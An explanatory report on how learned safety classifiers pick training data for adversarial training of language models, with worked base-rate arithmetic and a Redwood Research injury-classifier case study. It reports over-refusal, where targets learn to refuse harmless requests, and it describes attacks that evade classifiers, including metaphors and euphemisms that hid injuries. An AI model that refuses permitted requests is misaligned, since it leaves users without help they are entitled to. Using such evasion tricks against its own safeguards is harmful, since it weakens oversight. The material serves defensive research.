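# Training-data selection by learned safety classifiers and its effect on adversarial training of language models

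## How a classifier chooses examples for adversarial training

Developers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning model more reliable. They search for inputs on which the model fails, a process called red-teaming, and then train the model on those inputs. For a language model, the failure is usually a harmful answer, such as instructions for a crime, and the input is a prompt written to elicit it. The model they want to make safer is the target model, and a second language model that writes the prompts is the attacker model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) write that the method requires attacks that cover enough of the inputs that could lead to catastrophe, which pushes developers towards very large numbers of attacks.

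The training step is mostly fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a fairly small set of chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's numerical weights to make that answer more probable after that prompt. For the chat versions of its Llama 2 models, Meta computed the training error only on the words of the answers and stopped collecting hand-written examples at 27,540 (*Llama 2*, 2023). The procedure doesn't check whether an answer is good, so training on a harmless question paired with a refusal makes the model more likely to refuse that question and similar ones.

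Someone has to decide which attacks worked and which answers are worth copying. People can do this for thousands of examples, but automated attackers produce far more. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot. At one minute per reply, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to label the answers. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran five-turn conversations against six models and called it impractical to have annotators label every response after every round. Labels also become outdated because retraining changes how the target model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, exercises in which people write the attacks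 yield good ones, but not in the volume or variety that training needs.

A safety classifier, meaning any learned model that scores text for harm, does most of the labelling, so its mistakes become training data. A label error is a training example marked harmful when it is harmless, or the reverse.

Early work relied on human attackers. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) borrowed a contest format from software security. The team built a classifier for offensive messages, paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it passed as safe, and retrained it on those messages, for three rounds of 1,000 attacks each. The classifier was the model under attack, and people supplied the labels. On the collected attacks, the final version scored 67.6 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed offensive messages and wrong flags, while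 a version trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions and a classifier to detect offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, 3.7% of the total, and the team used the questions that drew those replies to train better attackers. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a learned score to select training data for both the attacker and the target in each round.

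### One round of the loop

The attacker model writes a batch of prompts, and the target model answers each one. A safety classifier then scores each prompt together with its answer. Developers set a threshold, and any pair that scores on the harmful side of it is flagged, whether or not it is actually harmful. A selection rule picks some of the pairs, and developers retrain the target, the attacker or both on them. The next round starts with the updated models.

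*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Its attacker rewrites plainly harmful requests from a public collection, with no stock attacks to copy from, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers them. The StrongREJECT scoring method records whether this target model refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0) and rates the answer from 0 to 1 for specificity (s) and convincingness (c). The bypass score is (1 − r)(s + c)/2. A separate judge model rates how far the answer fulfils the original request, and the attacker's reward is the product of the two scores. An answer with s = 0.8 and c = 0.6 that half fulfils the request gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while a refusal gets 0. Multiplying the scores also stops the attacker from getting a high reward by removing the harm from the request.

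The researchers then trained the target on about 800 rewrites that had got past it. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the target for refusing, which raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48%. Next, they sampled several answers to each rewrite, kept the best confirmed refusal, and fine-tuned the target on these refusals mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. Across five attack methods not used in training, the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 to 0.272. Language models did the scoring in both training and testing, so a blind spot common to both would not show up in that drop.

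### Three kinds of safety classifier

A moderation classifier learns from text labeled safe or unsafe. A traditional classifier never sees the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The Qwen Team trained a large classifier of this kind on 1.19 million samples (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Some samples came in pairs with matching wording, such as "how to make a bomb" and "how to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. Other language models voted on many of the labels.

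Doubling the share of safe samples made the classifier more permissive about borderline text. The team responded by adding a middle label, "controversial", which developers can count as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). On Aegis, a public benchmark, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 under the strict setting and 76.0 under the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark the order reversed, with 68.8 for strict and 81.3 for loose. The same classifier produced all four scores, so the better setting depended on how each benchmark defined harm.

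A safety reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one under safety guidelines, and training pushes its score above the other's. The basic form of the loss that Meta minimised is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores appears. Add 5 to every score and the loss does not move, so training settles which of two answers ranks higher but not where safe ends and harmful begins. Developers have to place that threshold themselves.

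Meta's comparisons gave little direct evidence on where to set the cutoff between safe and unsafe answers, since only 18% of the safety pairs contained one of each. The reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those in which they saw almost no difference, which is close to chance. Meta also warns in *Llama 2* that accuracy can degrade quickly once the chat model starts producing answers unlike those in the comparison data. Adversarial training causes that kind of change, and Meta gathered new comparisons from the latest model before each round of tuning.

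A prompted judge is a general language model that receives written instructions and returns a verdict, without being trained for the task. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a rubric for scoring the target's answer between 0 and 1. An answer must be on topic and either harmful or detailed to score above 0, so a detailed but harmless answer can still receive some score. Changing the policy only requires editing the instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are similar, but OpenAI fine-tuned them to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that processing a policy for every item takes a lot of time and computing power.

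Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for such a judge. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared their intent judge with three of the paper's authors on 100 exchanges and found a correlation of 0.841 with the human average. The three humans agreed with one another only moderately, with pairwise kappas from 0.467 to 0.702, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A high score means harm in some classifiers and safety in others. Perez, Bullwinkel, Markasserithodi and their colleagues use classifiers that give higher scores to harmful text. A safety reward model gives higher scores to safe answers. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a list of swear words scored 0.02 and a refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91. Lowering the threshold therefore flags more text as harmful if the score measures harm, and less if it measures safety.

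### Four uses of a scored example

The effect of a classifier error depends on what developers do with the misclassified exchange. Suppose one user asks how to kill a frozen program on her laptop, and another asks how to kill the security program on a colleague's laptop without the colleague noticing. The target model gives both users working steps, and the classifier misjudges both exchanges. It flags the first because of the word "kill" and passes the second as routine technical support.

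Developers can pair a flagged prompt with a refusal and train the target on the pair. If the classifier wrongly flags a question about a frozen program, the target learns to refuse such harmless questions, which is called over-refusal. A harmful request that the classifier misses, such as the one about the colleague's laptop, never enters the selected set, so the target continues to help with it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate answers for safety from 1 to 5, took the 3,808 questions whose answers scored below 3, and trained the target to prefer safer replies to them. The target's safety scores improved, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, rose from 2.8% to 16.0%.

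Correct flags can also cause over-refusal when real attacks look like innocent requests. The CHASE target complied with only 44.4% of the same 250 prompts, although it refused none of 100 ordinary requests. Its refusals clustered on fiction, games and figures of speech. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the attacks, which often used fictional framings.

Flagged prompts can also be used to train the attacker. Here the wrong flag rewards the attacker for generating questions about frozen programs, so the next batch contains more of them and the error grows each round. The attacker gets no reward for the missed harm, so it gradually stops generating prompts like the security-program request, and the search no longer covers a real weakness. Perez and colleagues consider missed harms the worse problem. They suggest moving the threshold so that the classifier flags more, and having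 people or other classifiers check the flagged items when many of the flags are wrong.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use one classifier score to reward both models. The attacker's reward is the score, and the target's is one minus the score. If the classifier wrongly flagged the exchange about the frozen program, the attacker would be rewarded for asking and the target penalised for answering. To counter this, the researchers mix in harmless requests and reward the target for answering them helpfully.

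The target model can also be trained to imitate the answers that the classifier doesn't flag. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one its reward model scored highest. If the classifier wrongly flags a good answer about frozen programs, that answer is left out of training, which matters little unless it happens to every question of that sort. Missing a harmful answer does much more damage, because the target is then trained to imitate its own instructions for disabling a colleague's security program as if they were good behaviour.

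Selecting for safety alone also encourages refusals, because a classifier almost never flags them. The Qwen Team tested a related set-up in which a target model earned reward only when Qwen3Guard judged its output safe. The share of test requests it refused rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the share was 5.3%, and a separate classifier still rated 98.1% of the answers safe.

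Finally, developers can discard flagged items and train on the rest. This removes the frozen-program exchange and keeps the security-program exchange, although nobody picked it as a model answer. Discarding flagged items can also help developers find harms that the classifier misses. Ziegler and colleagues, who were training a classifier to detect injuries in stories, used a language model to paraphrase passages whose injuries the classifier had already missed. They discarded every paraphrase that the classifier flagged, and human labellers checked which of the rest really described an injury.

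## How error rates and base rates determine what is selected

A classifier that flags the question about the frozen program and passes the one about the colleague's security program has made one false positive and one false negative. Three numbers determine how many such errors reach the training data. The base rate $b$ is the share of harmful items in the pool before selection. The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of harmful items the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless items it flags. Because $b$ depends on the pool rather than the classifier, the same classifier can select a good training set from one pool and a useless one from another.

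### Precision

Take a pool of 100,000 prompts with their answers, 1% of them harmful, and a classifier with $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful pairs. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless pairs, which comes to 4,950. Of the 5,850 flagged pairs, then, only about 15% are harmful. This share is the classifier's precision on that pool. In symbols, the flagged share of the pool is

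$$q = tb + f(1-b)$$

and the precision is

$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

The unflagged pairs include the harm that the classifier missed. Their harmful share is

$$\frac{(1-t)b}{1-q}$$

The table applies these formulas to 100,000 pairs at four base rates, with the same classifier throughout.

| Base rate | Harmful pairs flagged | Harmless pairs flagged | Precision | Harmful share of the unflagged set |
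|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.01% |

As the base rate falls below 10%, the number of wrong flags hardly changes but the number of correct flags falls toward zero, so precision drops sharply. This hurts developers who train refusals on flagged prompts. Developers who discard flagged pairs and keep the rest benefit from a low base rate, because a smaller share of what they keep is harmful. That share is nearly a tenth at a base rate of 50% and almost zero at 0.1%, though at 0.1% they also discard about 55 harmless pairs for every harmful one.

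Most people's first guess on a problem like this is far too high because they overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

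Axelsson studied software that watches computer logs for break-ins. A small site might produce a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-positive rate $f$ of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Missing some intrusions lowers precision much less. With $f$ at 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches 70% of them still has a precision of 58%. The classifier in the table behaves the same way. At a base rate of 1%, raising $t$ from 90% to 100% would lift precision from 15% to 17%, while halving $f$ would lift it to 27%.

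Benchmark scores can hide the effect of base rates. The classifier in the table has an F1 score of 92 on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but only 26 on a pool with 1% harm. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, doesn't show this drop. It stays between 92% and 95% in every row of the table, and a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% in the last row. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, stopped auditing randomly chosen labels because harm was so rare in their data that annotators and auditors agreed on almost everything. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. Prompts from an attacker model draw harmful answers more often than ordinary traffic does, at least until the target model improves.

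### The odds form

Odds make the calculation quicker and show what a developer would need. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the harmful part of the flagged set by the harmless part gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a pair is harmful by $t/f$, whatever the pool's base rate. For the classifier in the table, this ratio is 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the 15% given earlier. If the classifier doesn't flag a pair, the odds are multiplied by $(1-t)/(1-f)$, here about a tenth. With a ratio of 18, correct flags outnumber wrong ones only if the base rate is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

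Suppose developers want 90% precision, which means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so $t/f$ must be at least 9 × 99 = 891. Since $t$ can't exceed 100%, $f$ can't exceed about 0.11%, or roughly one wrong flag for every 900 harmless pairs. At a base rate of 10%, the same precision requires a ratio of only 81.

Judges of adversarial answers can fall well short of either figure. The set of judges chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so it flagged hazardous answers about 2.2 times as often as safe ones. In a pool where 10% of answers are hazardous, its precision would be about 20%.

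### Moving the threshold

Developers can change $t$ and $f$ by moving the threshold. If a high score means harm, raising the threshold lowers both rates. Precision improves if $f$ falls by a larger factor than $t$.

Raising the threshold to improve precision can exclude most harmful pairs, as an idealised example shows. Assume that the scores of harmless and harmful pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%. To get 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, developers must raise the threshold until $f$ is about 0.04%, which reduces $t$ to about a third. From 100,000 pairs, they then select roughly 330 harmful ones and 37 harmless ones, compared with 900 and 4,950 at the original threshold.

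This training set is much cleaner, and better for some purposes, but its 330 harmful pairs are the ones with the highest scores, which tend to be blatant. The other 670 harmful pairs, including most of the attacks that are hard for the classifier to recognise, stay in the unflagged pool. A target trained on the selected set therefore learns from attacks that a classifier already detects easily.

Lowering the threshold raises both $t$ and $f$. This suits developers who discard flagged items, since missing a harmful item is worse for them than losing a harmless one. At the extreme, a classifier that flags everything catches every harmful item but also flags every harmless one, so $t$ and $f$ are both 100%.

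The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $t$ against $f$ for every possible threshold. A classifier that flags at random lies on the diagonal, where $t = f$, and its flagged set contains the same share of harmful examples as the pool. Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve, but raising the curve requires a better classifier or extra information, such as a human check.

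The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, for the judge JailJudge on answers from a Llama model. The test was hard because another classifier had already flagged every answer in it, which removed the harmless answers that were easiest to recognize. Still, no threshold gives a useful selection when the AUROC is this low.

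### Several answers to each prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a target may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Developers therefore sample several answers to each prompt and keep the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If each answer is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

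Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to show how much sampling alone can raise an attack success rate. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. A judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

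The same formula, with $f$ in place of $p$, gives the chance that a harmless prompt gets at least one wrong flag. If $f$ is 5% and the errors are independent, that chance is 40% with ten answers and 92% with 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 attempts on one request. With that many answers, even a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag a harmless prompt 63% of the time.

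Sampling more answers per prompt finds more real weaknesses, but it also selects more prompts that have none. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 100 weak prompts draw a harmful answer one time in ten and the other 900 never do. The classifier flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. With one answer per prompt, it selects about 14 weak prompts and 45 others. With ten answers per prompt, and one flag enough for selection, it selects about 77 weak prompts and 361 others. If developers require two flags out of ten, it selects about 40 weak prompts and 78 others. This stricter rule has the highest precision of the three, at 34%, but it loses almost half of the weak prompts selected when one flag in ten was enough.

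Breast-cancer screening provides a large real-world test of the formula. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) covers 903,495 women in the United States. Annual examinations had a false-positive rate of 6.8% with newer, three-dimensional mammograms and 8.2% with standard digital ones. Over ten annual examinations, an estimated 49.6% and 56.3% of women, respectively, would have at least one false alarm. The formula, which assumes independent errors, gives 51% and 57%, so it comes close on average.

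It does much worse for particular groups. Among women in their forties who had the newer type of examination, the ten-year figure was 31.0% for those with the least dense breast tissue and 67.3% for those with the most. Harmless prompts probably differ in the same way, since some are worded more like an attack than others. In the extreme case, 5% of harmless prompts would draw a flag on every answer and the rest never would. Ten answers would then produce no more wrongly selected prompts than one, and requiring a second flag wouldn't remove any of them.

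### The falling base rate

Successful adversarial training lowers the base rate of harmful answers in the next round, because the target model refuses more of the attacks. The classifier still flags harmless answers at the same rate.

Suppose each round produces 10,000 pairs, and the harmful share starts at 20% and halves every round. In the first round, the classifier flags 1,800 harmful pairs and 400 harmless ones, for a precision of 82%. In the third, it flags 450 harmful pairs and 475 harmless ones, so most flags are wrong. In the fourth, it flags 225 harmful pairs and 488 harmless ones, and precision falls to 32%. Each round, the developers get fewer real attacks, and a larger share of the refusals they train into the target are answers to harmless questions.

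A rule that selects a fixed number of examples limits precision when harmful examples are rare. If developers always take the 500 highest-scoring pairs and only 100 pairs are harmful, precision can't exceed 20%, however good the classifier is.

Vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, made the disease rarer while laboratories kept examining cell samples by the old method. As a result, a smaller share of abnormal screening results led to a diagnosis. Lei, Ploner and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of HPV vaccination on cervical screening performance*, followed 153,250 Swedish women screened at the age of 23. Among unvaccinated women, 69.9% of strongly abnormal results led to a diagnosis of precancerous changes or worse, compared with 57.4% among women who had started vaccination before they turned 17. For mildly abnormal results, the shares were 18.9%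 and 9.3%.

The mild results show the mechanism most clearly. They were almost as common in vaccinated women as in unvaccinated women (10.7% against 12.2%), but led to half as many diagnoses. Vaccination explains only part of that drop, because Sweden also changed how it followed up mild results in 2015. A simulation in *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* produced both changes in the table above. As more people were vaccinated, positive results became less reliable and negative results became more reliable.

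Rarity may also lower $t$ itself when people do the checking. According to the review *Productive or Transforming?*, laboratory staff who seldom see abnormal cells may become worse at spotting them. Human reviewers of flagged answers could have the same trouble in late rounds.

Developers can slow the decline by retraining the attacker each round, which may uncover new weaknesses and push the base rate back up. Over-refusal can disguise the decline. Once the target has learned to refuse questions about frozen programs, the classifier receives only refusals to those questions and stops flagging the answers. The flagged share then falls, which looks the same on a chart as a gain in safety.

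### Recovering the true rate from the flagged rate

The flagged share $q$ is easy to count, and developers often treat it as the share of harmful answers. Epidemiologists dealt with the same confusion decades ago. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and supplied a correction. Rearranging the formula for $q$ gives it:

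$$b = \frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nothing were harmful, and the denominator rescales what is left. For the classifier with $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, a flagged rate of 8% means that about 3.5% of answers are harmful. If the flagged rate falls by a quarter to 6% after a round of training, the harmful share falls by two-thirds to about 1.2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models used as judges and show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below $f/(f+1-t)$ and too low when it is above. For the classifier here, that value is 33%. Most adversarial pools will have a true rate below 33% after a few rounds, so their raw attack success rates will be too high.

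The flagged rate alone is weak evidence of how accurate the flags are. Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies. If its true-positive rate $t$ was 90% and its false-positive rate $f$ was 1%, about 74% of those flags were right. With the same $t$ and an $f$ of 3%, about 20% were right. But if a classifier does better than chance, its $f$ can't exceed its flagged rate, because the correction would then return a negative number.

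When harm is rare, a small error in $f$ can greatly change the estimated harmful share. With a flagged rate of 6%, an $f$ of 4% instead of 5% would double the estimate, from 1.2% to 2.3%. To measure an $f$ of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 1,800 harmless items. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labelling work between harmful and harmless items. At this flagged rate, the rule gives about eleven harmless items for each harmful one.

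Measuring $t$ is harder because the harms the classifier missed are in the unflagged set, which nobody checks. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that medical researchers often confirm a diagnosis only in people who tested positive. Developers who check only flagged pairs learn the precision and can estimate $f$ fairly well, but they learn nothing about $t$. Checking the unflagged pairs is slow because, at a base rate of 1%, a reviewer would read about 940 of them for each missed harm.

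A very low $t$ can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service transactions that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and in one case flagged nothing. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the value of $t$. Yet if 5 of 100 conversations are faulty and the judge has a 20% chance of catching each fault, it will miss all five about 33% of the time.

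The correction also does not always save human labelling. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. None of the seven produced a corrected estimate with a smaller margin of error than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one of the cheaper judges did produce a corrected estimate with a smaller margin.

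### Where the arithmetic breaks

Every calculation so far treats $t$ and $f$ as fixed. If they are, values measured in the first round still apply in the third, whereas precision changes whenever the base rate does. Lee and colleagues show that the correction therefore stays valid when the base rate changes, while several rival methods do not. But the correction requires the classifier to treat each class of answers, harmful and harmless, the same way before and after the change. Retraining the target alters the answers themselves, so this condition may not hold.

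Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models that both produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is right on 80% of answers from each, but the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. These figures imply that $t$ and $f$ are 90% and 30% on the first model and 76% and 16% on the second. The paper also collects real cases, including one in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe styles of answer for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

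Error rates also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, and the target may respond with confused text that a judge counts as a success. Such an attack has a higher $f$ than one written in plain English, so the classifier will select too many of its failures. New attacks can also lower $t$. In the tests of break-in detectors that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Adversarial training searches for new attacks, so a $t$ measured on old ones is probably too high.

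These shifts can make the correction introduce error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that, for judges that mark exam answers right or wrong, the error in the corrected result grows in proportion to $1/(t-f)$. One judge had a $t-f$ of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler reused one model's error rates for the other, the corrected comparison could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a large enough mismatch, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. A developer who measures $t$ and $f$ on the target before training and applies them to the target afterwards makes the same kind of comparison.

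Averages over topics can hide concentrated errors even when nothing shifts. Suppose $f$ is 1% for nine-tenths of harmless prompts and 41% for the remaining tenth, which use violent figures of speech. The average is still 5%, and the precision in the table doesn't change, but 82% of the wrong flags now come from that one tenth. Training on these flags consistently teaches the target to refuse questions about how to kill a program, whereas scattered errors might have partly cancelled out. With ten answers per prompt, 19% of harmless prompts would get at least one flag, compared with 40% if $f$ were 5% for every prompt, and that 19% would include nearly every prompt with a violent figure of speech.

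Correlated errors also limit how much a second classifier can improve precision. If two classifiers each have a $t/f$ of 18 and make independent errors, requiring both to flag a pair multiplies the odds by 18 × 18 = 324. At a base rate of 1%, precision would rise from 15% to 77%. If the second classifier repeats the first one's mistakes, precision stays at 15%. Real classifiers fall somewhere between, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Agreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a flag is right, and developers can measure how much the errors overlap only by having people check the pairs that both classifiers flagged.

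## An injury classifier whose selected examples were all checked by people

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, had people check every attack before using it for training. Its classifier, with 304 million parameters, was very small by current standards. The project is still useful because the human labels show how often the classifier's score alone would have been wrong, which developers who rely on automatic labels can't measure.

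### Filtering a story generator

The generator was a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was supposed to continue the story without describing an injury. Ziegler and colleagues left the generator unchanged and trained a classifier to score each new sentence from 0 to 1 for injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. They therefore applied adversarial training to the classifier, as Dinan and colleagues did in their work on offensive messages. An attack succeeded if it described an injury but got a low score.

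The researchers gave their labellers a broad definition of injury. A sentence counted if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, as did illness and death.

By this definition, injuries were rare in ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 randomly drawn snippets, each made up of three sentences from a story and a fourth from the generator, 2.4% were injurious. To give the first classifier more injuries to learn from, the researchers searched the stories with hand-written rules. One rule matched passages that had the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and didn't mention food such as bread. These searches raised the share of injurious snippets to 10% in a training set of 166,210. The researchers also repeated the injurious snippets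 up to five times to make the two classes more equal in size.

### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. The researchers wanted a limit that contractors could reach but that would still make each mistake count heavily in training. With the usual loss function, a snippet describing an injury adds −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, to the training error if it scores 0.05, compared with about 0.05 if it scores 0.95. The contractors produced 1,492 examples.

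The second round was the paraphrasing mentioned earlier. GPT-3 gave each example new names and details but kept the events, until the researchers had five to ten unflagged paraphrases per example, 12,514 in total. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler said that this produced data much faster because people can check a snippet for an injury more quickly than they can write one.

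For the third round, contractors rewrote snippets that already contained an injury, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This round yielded 4,904 rewrites. Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, reports that simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed. Metaphors worked better, such as describing blood as "wine-colored wetness". It also worked better to state what a character had to do to avoid being hurt and then say that she had failed to do it.

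In all three rounds, a low score only made a snippet a candidate. Labellers who didn't know where the snippet came from then decided whether it described an injury. The researchers trained on both the injurious and the harmless snippets, using those labels.

### What the labels found

Most of the low-scoring snippets were not successful attacks.

| Round | Snippets | Share labelled injurious | Approximate number injurious |
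|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |
| All three | 18,910 | 34% | 6,360 |

Without the labellers, the researchers could have assumed that every snippet below 0.05 was a successful attack and marked all 18,910 as injurious. About 12,550 of those labels, or two-thirds, would have disagreed with the human ones, and training on them would have taught the classifier to flag harmless sentences. The true error would have been somewhat smaller, because labellers could also answer "Unsure", which the researchers treated as injurious in training. Among the rewrites, "Unsure" made up 30% of the labels at first and 20% by the end.

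The researchers could instead have trusted the classifier and labeled every example it scored below 0.05 as harmless. A third of those labels would have been wrong. Because the mislabeled examples would have been the 6,360 injuries that the attacks had uncovered, training would have reinforced the mistakes it was meant to remove.

The paraphrases did worst, partly because the researchers paraphrased all the manual examples, including the 54% that weren't injurious. If harmless examples stayed harmless, fewer than half of the paraphrases of injurious examples kept the injury. Discarding the flagged paraphrases made this worse, because paraphrases that lose the injury are likely to score low and be kept. For example, if 60 of 100 paraphrases kept the injury, and the classifier flagged 80% of those and 5% of the others, only 12 of the 50 unflagged paraphrases would be injurious. The injurious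 share would fall from 60% to 24%.

The rewriting tool had a similar weakness, because it didn't separate replacement words that hid the injury from the classifier from those that removed it from the story. Contractors had to tell them apart, and many submitted borderline cases. In one rewrite, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound a certain man, and the story ends with his message that it will probably snow, implying that he did. After the researchers began showing contractors how labellers had judged their work, the share of submissions labelled clearly injurious rose from 40% to 70%.

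Pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks written for the final test, compared with 0.39% of the random test snippets. Human checks are therefore least reliable on the examples that adversarial training tends to select.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacks. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets that the two scored very differently. One of the two had to be wrong, but often its mistake was flagging a harmless snippet, and the researchers wanted snippets whose injuries a classifier had missed. The model's snippets were also repetitive, and the team dropped the idea.

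Ziegler described a more basic problem with automation in the interview. If another model could tell whether a rewritten snippet still described an injury, the researchers should have used that model as their classifier. Filan objected that an automated attacker could still help if people labelled what it wrote, since their labels would add new information. Ziegler agreed that this could be a good way to find where the classifier was likely to be wrong.

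### Discarding what the classifier flags

The researchers wanted the finished filter to use the strictest threshold that didn't spoil the stories. They had people compare pairs of sentences from the generator, and used the answers to estimate how often readers would prefer a filtered sentence to an unfiltered one, with 50% meaning no loss of quality. They then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this rate was above 48%. That threshold was about 0.002, and the filter rejected any sentence that scored higher.

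To see what the attacks added, the researchers trained one classifier only on ordinary snippets and others on sets of the same size in which attacks replaced some of the snippets. The table compares the first classifier with the one whose training set included attacks from all three rounds.

| | Ordinary snippets only | With all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test snippets missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
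| Harmless test snippets flagged | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injury rate after filtering | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per successful attack, without it | 20 | 44 |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a successful attack. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where a version trained only on the manual attacks missed three injuries instead of two. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so training probably created few new weaknesses.

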